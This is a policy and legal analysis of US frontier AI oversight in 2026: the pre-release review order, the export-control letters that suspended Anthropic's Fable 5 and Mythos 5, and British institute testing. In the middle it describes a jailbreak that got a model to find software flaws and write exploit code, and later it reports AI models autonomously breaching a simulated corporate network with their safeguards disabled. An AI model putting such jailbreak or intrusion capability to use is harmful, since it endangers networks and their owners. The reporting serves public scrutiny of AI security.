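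Protect Democracy objects to the review process itself as well as its secrecy. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the nonprofit's own account of the case, argues that the administration set up the process without any legal authority and now chooses which companies may release products and which customers may have them. In its lawsuit, the group calls the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. But the government hardly needs a statute to ask a company for early access, so whether it lacked legal authority depends on whether companies can refuse.

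Members of Congress have objected too. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to ask the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and what justified the export restrictions on Anthropic. They wanted public rules instead of temporary instructions that kept changing. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

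### CAISI's reduced role

The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI has testing agreements with the main developers. Its parent, NIST, is one of several bodies that the lead departments consult. An intelligence agency decides which models to review.

The unit was poorly equipped to compete for the job. A November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, put the unit's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director arrived in April and lost the post within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

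Accounts of new limits on CAISI's work and on its public reports date from June 2026, but their original source is unclear. The Associated Press story offers firmer evidence on publication. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely AI systems performed. This is consistent with a restriction in June but does not prove one. Staff were also reportedly asked to answer informally to the White House. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre influence and money, which it lacks.

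If CAISI publishes nothing, the new process will not inform the public either. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and the order provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers but not with the public.

### The September Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of voluntary commitments with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls the pact the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all kinds of AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the pledge the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The headline's phrase "morally binding" implies that the plan is not legally binding.

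The executive order has government testers examine one ability of a model, while the Accord covers how a company supervises its own work and relies largely on auditors the company hires to check it. The Accord could cover things the order misses, such as internal use, but that depends heavily on how independent the auditors are and what they get to see. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", and as of early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

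A demand for incident reports followed in October. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies, with xAI now listed under its parent SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably apply them.

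In October, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, questioned whether the White House task force behind these dates had the necessary expertise and outside relationships. A month later CISA was still not a member, although the June order makes it one of the lead agencies. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, thought its absence could hamper work with the operators of critical infrastructure, whom early access is meant to protect.

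The same few people also hold several of the important posts. In late November the administration's intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, who already had AI duties, was due to run the cyber director's office temporarily while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That office tells developers which trusted partners it has cleared.

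### How voluntary is the process?

In July the under secretary who heads BIS, the export-control bureau, said the bureau has tools to limit models whose developers don't take part in the process. BIS had used one of them against Anthropic in June, so the companies had reason to take him seriously.

His remark fits poorly with the word "voluntary", but it does not contradict the order's text. Fenwick reads section 3(c) as barring the government from turning the review into a licensing requirement, but the wording only rules out reading this section as a source of licensing power. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. These include powers under the export-control rules, which BIS could use against a single developer by sending an is-informed letter.

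A company that needed an export licence could still sell its model to Americans, so requiring one is different from banning a release. But the threat would be serious for a developer with customers around the world and foreign engineers on its staff. BIS would in principle need a security or foreign-policy reason for the restriction, and staying out of a voluntary programme is not obviously one. However, because the threshold for dangerous hacking ability is secret, a company that suspected BIS of punishing it for not taking part would find it hard to show that its model was harmless by the government's standard.

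Government purchasing adds to the pressure. Fenwick observes that the government is a significant customer for many of these companies, and they had all watched what the Pentagon did to Anthropic in February and March. In 高's article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system. She thinks that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, the company has no real room to refuse.

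Ji may be right about that situation, but there is no public case of the government penalising a developer solely for declining a review. The companies also have their own reasons to take part, since the NSA knows things about hacking that they don't, and early warning of a dangerous ability could help them avoid a disaster. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and Anthropic wants testing to be compulsory. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of coercion. OpenAI's staged release in June is somewhat better evidence, because officials controlled who got access and making most customers wait had a commercial cost. Still, without the correspondence it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI feared a penalty or simply agreed with the request.

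Developers can legally decline review before release. But those with closed models, federal contracts and many foreign users appear to have so much to lose by declining that few are likely to do it. Developers of open-weight models don't currently face this choice because the government has not asked to review their models.

### Flexible arrangements or published rules

The best argument for the voluntary route is its speed. The government had a framework two months after the order, and a staged release even sooner. In August, Congress had a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, but had not passed a law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who favours binding rules, has warned that in the years Congress takes to legislate, AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Even someone who wants a statute might therefore want an interim arrangement.

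Officials can also revise a benchmark as models improve, whereas a number in a statute may be out of date by the time it takes effect. There is a reasonable case for keeping hacking tests secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the September commitments as a path towards self-regulation but acknowledges that they leave other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

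None of this requires the procedure to be secret as well. A start-up that was not at the August meeting cannot read the terms it may later have to meet. A bank cannot find out how to become a trusted partner or why a competitor got access first. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. The danger of mistakes is perhaps the more persuasive point, because it does not assume bad faith.

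The largest developers disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard that overrides state laws. Anthropic supports mandatory tests, independent evaluation and giving the government power to block high-risk models, and it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google proposes that an independent body, backed by the industry and under federal oversight, verify voluntary safety audits. It also proposes updating existing law on matters such as child safety and copyright.

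*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy paper by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes more modest changes that would keep the process voluntary. Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. She also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

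Publishing the criteria seems to have little downside. They need not reveal anything about the tests, and they would let a utility that isn't a customer of any developer make a case for early access. The proposal for assessors is less certain to work. Developers don't fund the centres, so Liu argues that the centres have no stake in the result, but several depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. The centres would be better placed to correct a technical mistake than to resist political pressure. Another layer of review would also take time out of a 30-day window, though Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure premises and suitable staff.

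Even with her changes, Executive Order 14409 would not let the government stop a release. When the government decided in June that foreigners should lose access to two models, it had to use export law.

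## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from both models, and by that night the public could no longer use Fable at all. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

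### Three letters in 18 days

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to the government. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that he called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. A Financial Times story, carried by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), reported that he spoke to officials on Friday and was concerned about frontier models in general more than about Anthropic.

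Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. On this timeline, the 90-minute deadline applied to the phone request, although several later accounts apply it to the letter.

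The order was an is-informed letter addressed to Anthropic alone. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, which News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the main demand. Anthropic had to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

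Two more letters followed, both addressed to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and not to Amodei.

| Date of letter | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence required for every foreign destination and every foreign person, including Anthropic's own staff |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 only | No licence needed for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's foreign employees |
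| 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement withdrawn, with a right to reimpose it |

In the second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in daily talks. Fable came back for users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos returned more slowly. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored Mythos to the American organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government over the other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. Those partners were apparently still waiting for a political decision, even though no licence rule blocked their access.

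### Why Americans lost access too

The order let Americans keep using both models. But Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order also covered deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Many people use models through other companies' products. A nurse in Ohio, for example, might type a question into hospital software that passes it to Fable. Anthropic would see that the request came from the software company's account, but not whether the nurse was an American or a Filipino on a work visa. In the second case, on Commerce's reading, Fable's answer would be an unlicensed export to the Philippines.

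Anthropic told the public that the order covered any "foreign national", but Lutnick's letter used the narrower legal term "foreign person", which excludes green card holders and refugees. The letter therefore barred fewer people, but they were no easier to identify.

Applying for licences would not have solved the problem quickly either. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreigners who used the models. The second letter instead named approved organisations and covered their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort those workers by nationality. That works for a list of companies defending power grids, but it would be hard to apply to a consumer product.

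Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. It made the order a problem for American customers, who might otherwise have ignored it. But Anthropic had a few hours' notice and faced criminal penalties for each mistake, so a cautious lawyer would probably have advised a complete shutdown anyway.

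### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and that for one of them the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

Administration officials described something much worse, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official said the government had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*,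 2026), but the administration has not published it.

Anthropic answered on the first night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws were minor, few and already known. It then tested weaker models, and its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

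These tests come from the company with the most to lose, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could have repeated them, and neither has publicly contradicted the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The tests show that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but they cannot rule out that a persistent attacker could have used a similar method to get something more dangerous out of Fable, which seems to be what worried officials.

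The two sides were also applying different standards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and because it has any dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good defence under the first standard but nearly irrelevant under the second. Hoefer takes the second more seriously than many critics do, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But the second standard would justify controls on almost every frontier model, and the government imposed none on OpenAI's, which had comparable abilities.

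Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to stop Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, had found the same flaws. The classifier may therefore have done more to reassure officials than to keep attackers from learning about the flaws.

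According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's reported view of the old safeguards is more awkward for the government, because they were in place when Lutnick wrote his letter. But CAISI has not published the tests, so this is the company's account of a government finding. Even strong safeguards can have a gap, and Anthropic itself thinks no developer can currently make a model proof against every jailbreak.

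### Recklessness or a misunderstanding

Officials justified the order partly by Anthropic's conduct. One told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness" and had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Another complained to Axios that colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and that "they screwed us". According to Sacks, as reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and Commerce then acted reluctantly.

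People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say officials demanded in the first call that it take Fable down but gave no details. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

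Administration officials gave the most detailed account of the later call, and it partly reconciles these stories. They said that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, urged Amodei to remove the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". So Amodei seems to have declined to withdraw Fable at once, which is different from refusing to repair it. Security experts told the Financial Times that such a repair would take weeks.

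Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested and cleared the model days earlier. Officials reply that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had publicly disclosed the possibility at launch, and the testers who cleared the model presumably knew about it too.

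Officials gave different accounts of what would end the ban. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could be enough. Another told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks. The second condition has little to do with Amazon's finding, since it would be a reason to delay any model that was very good at hacking.

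Another reported motive was a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that this report had a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter with it. A third reported motive was concern about a South Korean partner. Lutnick's first letter gives no reasons, so it supports neither explanation.

Some observers suspected the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged them by writing that "every passing day" proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of his department. Sacks denied any connection. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a security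 researcher quoted in the same article, blamed the company for advertising its product as something close to a weapon. Hegseth's remark shows hostility in the cabinet, but he did not issue the order, and the speed of the settlement suggests Commerce was willing to let Anthropic back onto the market.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on dual-use exports, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach certain countries' military-intelligence services.

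Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security, an online journal of national-security law. The letters let BIS act the same day, without publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Earlier letters typically concerned particular buyers who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, while the Anthropic letter covered all foreign buyers.

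#### Is a model "technology"?

In export law, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The design of a jet engine is technology because someone can build the engine from it. It is less clear what item a general-purpose AI model would be the technology for, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter does not identify one. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before Fable existed.

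The government's case is strongest for the model weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers them the part most clearly suited to export controls. The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in a January 2025 rule, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

The 2018 Act is meant for new technologies, so the lack of a current listing does not settle the matter. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. But section 4817 first requires the president to lead a regular interagency process to identify emerging technologies, and the power to impose interim controls seems to apply to technologies identified through that process.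 On 18 June, in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the procedures for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked for the evidence behind the order and whether rival models had faced the same test.

Even if Commerce could control the weights, that would not have shut out any ordinary customers, because they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back without ever receiving the weights.

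#### Is remote use an export?

BIS had addressed this question for other software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. It said that letting someone abroad use software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. The software industry has relied on those opinions since, and according to Mayer Brown they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

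In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

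Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the deemed export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States and requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

Commerce could respond that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In a method called distillation, they send the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs despite that possibility, so the essay argues that the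 possibility of distillation probably shouldn't turn access to a model into a release either. The analogy is good as a reading of the regulations but weaker as a policy argument, since distillation may be much easier to carry out at scale.

Commerce could also have tried to control particular answers. If Fable told a foreign engineer how to make a controlled weapon component, that answer might be controlled technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that model outputs, judged one exchange at a time, can sometimes meet the definition. But the letter also covered a French student asking Fable to check her grammar, who would receive no controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all answers would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Fable's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. A court reviewing that justification would have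 to return to the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

The regulations exempt published software, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption because Fable was so widely available. This argument seems less promising because Anthropic had never published the model in the sense of letting anyone have a copy, even though millions of people could use it.

#### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

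Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence services in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries on two further lists. Paragraph (a) generally requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is going to one of these services. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports whether or not the exporter knows. BIS created these controls in January 2021 because the 2018 Act called for controls on support for foreign military intelligence (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, 2021).

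There is a plausible argument for extending the restrictions beyond the named countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, and Anthropic would not know. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of military-intelligence use some factual basis. If Anthropic cannot tell which customers are fronts, the only sure way to keep the service from them is to require a license for every customer.

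But on that reasoning the list of countries would have almost no effect, since someone could divert nearly any online product through a third country. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that the exports be "specific". A British bank and a Canadian engineer in Seattle are not military-intelligence users on any ordinary reading, and the letter did not explain how their use would lead to one. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented. This looks like the harder of Lutnick's two grounds to defend for so broad a ban. The other, section 4817, has no list of countries but raises a question of procedure that remains unanswered.

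On 15 June, Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", but he did not yet have the letter and had to guess at its legal basis. The lawyers who wrote after Bloomberg published the letter were more doubtful, mainly because the government had relied on section 744.22 and claimed the power to control remote use.

The order was a poor match for the problem officials described, whether or not it was legal. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose, since it kept the model from allied governments when they were supposed to be using it for cyber-defence. And if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable running for Americans, an American criminal could still have used the same jailbreak.

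### Foreign researchers inside the company

The first letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. By Friday night, an engineer on a work visa who had helped build Fable needed a licence to open it. The government's legal position was relatively strong for employees who work directly with the weights, because access to the weights probably counts as a release of technology. Rozenshtein noted that the order might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

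Staff also lacked information. Some first heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models and later that someone had found a serious vulnerability, according to a New York Times report relayed in NDTV's *US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. One employee asked colleagues whether anyone knew what to believe.

The second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. For four days, a foreign engineer could work on Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This makes little sense as a security measure and may have reflected the order in which the negotiators reached agreement.

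Other companies took the order as a warning. By one estimate, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a similar letter to any large developer could have stopped much of its research. The Information reported that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The Financial Times reported that the industry was negotiating to let these employees keep working on advanced models. If so, the companies did not think the 26 June exemption settled the matter for anyone but Anthropic.

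Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. There is no evidence yet that it did, and 18 days is a short time to arrange such a move. But the withdrawal letter applied only to these two models, so researchers choosing between American and foreign employers could not assume that they would have access to the next model.

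### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists these commitments from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Commerce may restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change".

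Anthropic published a fuller list the same day:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, share the new safeguards for testing, and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the executive order. Officials will see its threat reports before the public does.
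- It will create teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Most of this extends work Anthropic was already doing, and the company presents it as cooperation rather than a condition of getting its models back. The timing makes that account hard to accept in full. The promise of early access is also looser than it may appear. Anthropic did not set a number of days or promise access before its own staff begin using a model, and its testing partners can report what they find but have no veto.

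Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the government's side of the bargain just as open-ended. The letter sets no test for when Commerce may reimpose the controls and provides no right to a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. A company in that position has a strong reason to agree to later requests, whatever it originally promised.

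Anthropic also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same and the technique opened only a narrow range of behaviour. With an agreed scale, officials could still have disputed those scores, but they and Anthropic would at least have been using the same criteria.

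### The July hearing

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. He acknowledged that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said they did not have to review the letter because, in his view, an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement.

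That answer covers how BIS sends letters but not the section 4817 process for identifying emerging technologies, which was the other half of Lutnick's legal case and the subject of the House members' question in June.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler would not confirm it and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claims that the government had approved Fable and that CAISI thought highly of its original safeguards. CAISI may have changed its mind after seeing Amazon's report, or the evaluation may have come from the NSA, but Kessler did not produce a document that would settle the question.

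Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security, though he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

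### Legion LegalTech v. United States

While Anthropic negotiated, its customer Legion LegalTech sued the US government. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that the company said each day without Fable reduced its chances of survival.

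Legion claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that Commerce exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That protection is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the law Lutnick cited, so Legion would have to persuade a court that it matters here.

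The case has no reported ruling. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, so the government could argue that the court has nothing left to cancel. Legion's best reply would be that Commerce dropped the licence requirement voluntarily and reserved the right to bring it back. Federal courts do not always dismiss a case when the defendant could resume what it was doing. Until a court decides whether a foreigner's use of a model is an export, BIS can send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer's lawyers will have no judgment to rely on.

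## Britain's AI Security Institute and its access to American models

As written, the June order applied to allied governments as well as foreign customers. Since 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had been testing American models before their release, always with the developers' permission. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October.

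### Access by consent

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The agreement at Bletchley Park that November brought in more companies and covered testing before and after release. Neither commitment specified a number of days, a level of access or a penalty for backing out. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the institute test a model before its release.

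That same month Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding under which their institutes would share information, work towards common methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum did not bind OpenAI or Anthropic or entitle British testers to any particular model, so the White House could ask the companies to hold models back without obviously breaching it.

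Britain has also signed agreements with individual developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. These two agreements cover the use of AI in public services and the wider economy as well as security research, and neither is legally binding. The AI Security Institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

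No British law compels a developer to hand over a model, so UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, can only ask for access. Two bills under discussion in autumn 2026 would not obviously change that. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government planned to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and have the government monitor possible precursors, but OpenAI and Anthropic train their models mostly in the United States.

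CAISI, the American testing unit, also relies on consent. In May 2026, Axios quoted a spokesperson as saying that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). But a developer that turns down the American government has to consider export letters and federal contracts, while one that turns down UK AISI mainly risks bad publicity and losing some free expert testing.

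### What the access has produced

In late 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of two joint pre-release tests, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. They tested o1's abilities in hacking, biology and software development. Each institute used its own problems and compared o1 with several earlier models. Both warned that limited time and resources had restricted their findings.

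The American and British institutes got opposite results when they tested whether o1 was better at hacking than the best earlier model. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45 percent and the best earlier model 35 percent. The British institute used 47, some of which it had written itself. Among those it rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, o1 solved 36 percent and the best earlier model 46 percent. The ten-point gap in the American test came to only four challenges, so neither result deserved much weight on its own.

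The tests have become much harder since then. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, called cyber ranges, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The hardest is Zero Energy, which the institute's technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes as a corporate network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in.

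The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. At that price, an attacker who managed to obtain the model without its safeguards could afford to try hundreds of networks.

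Real networks would be harder in at least one way, because Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9 also notes that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with it. The NCSC still told organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

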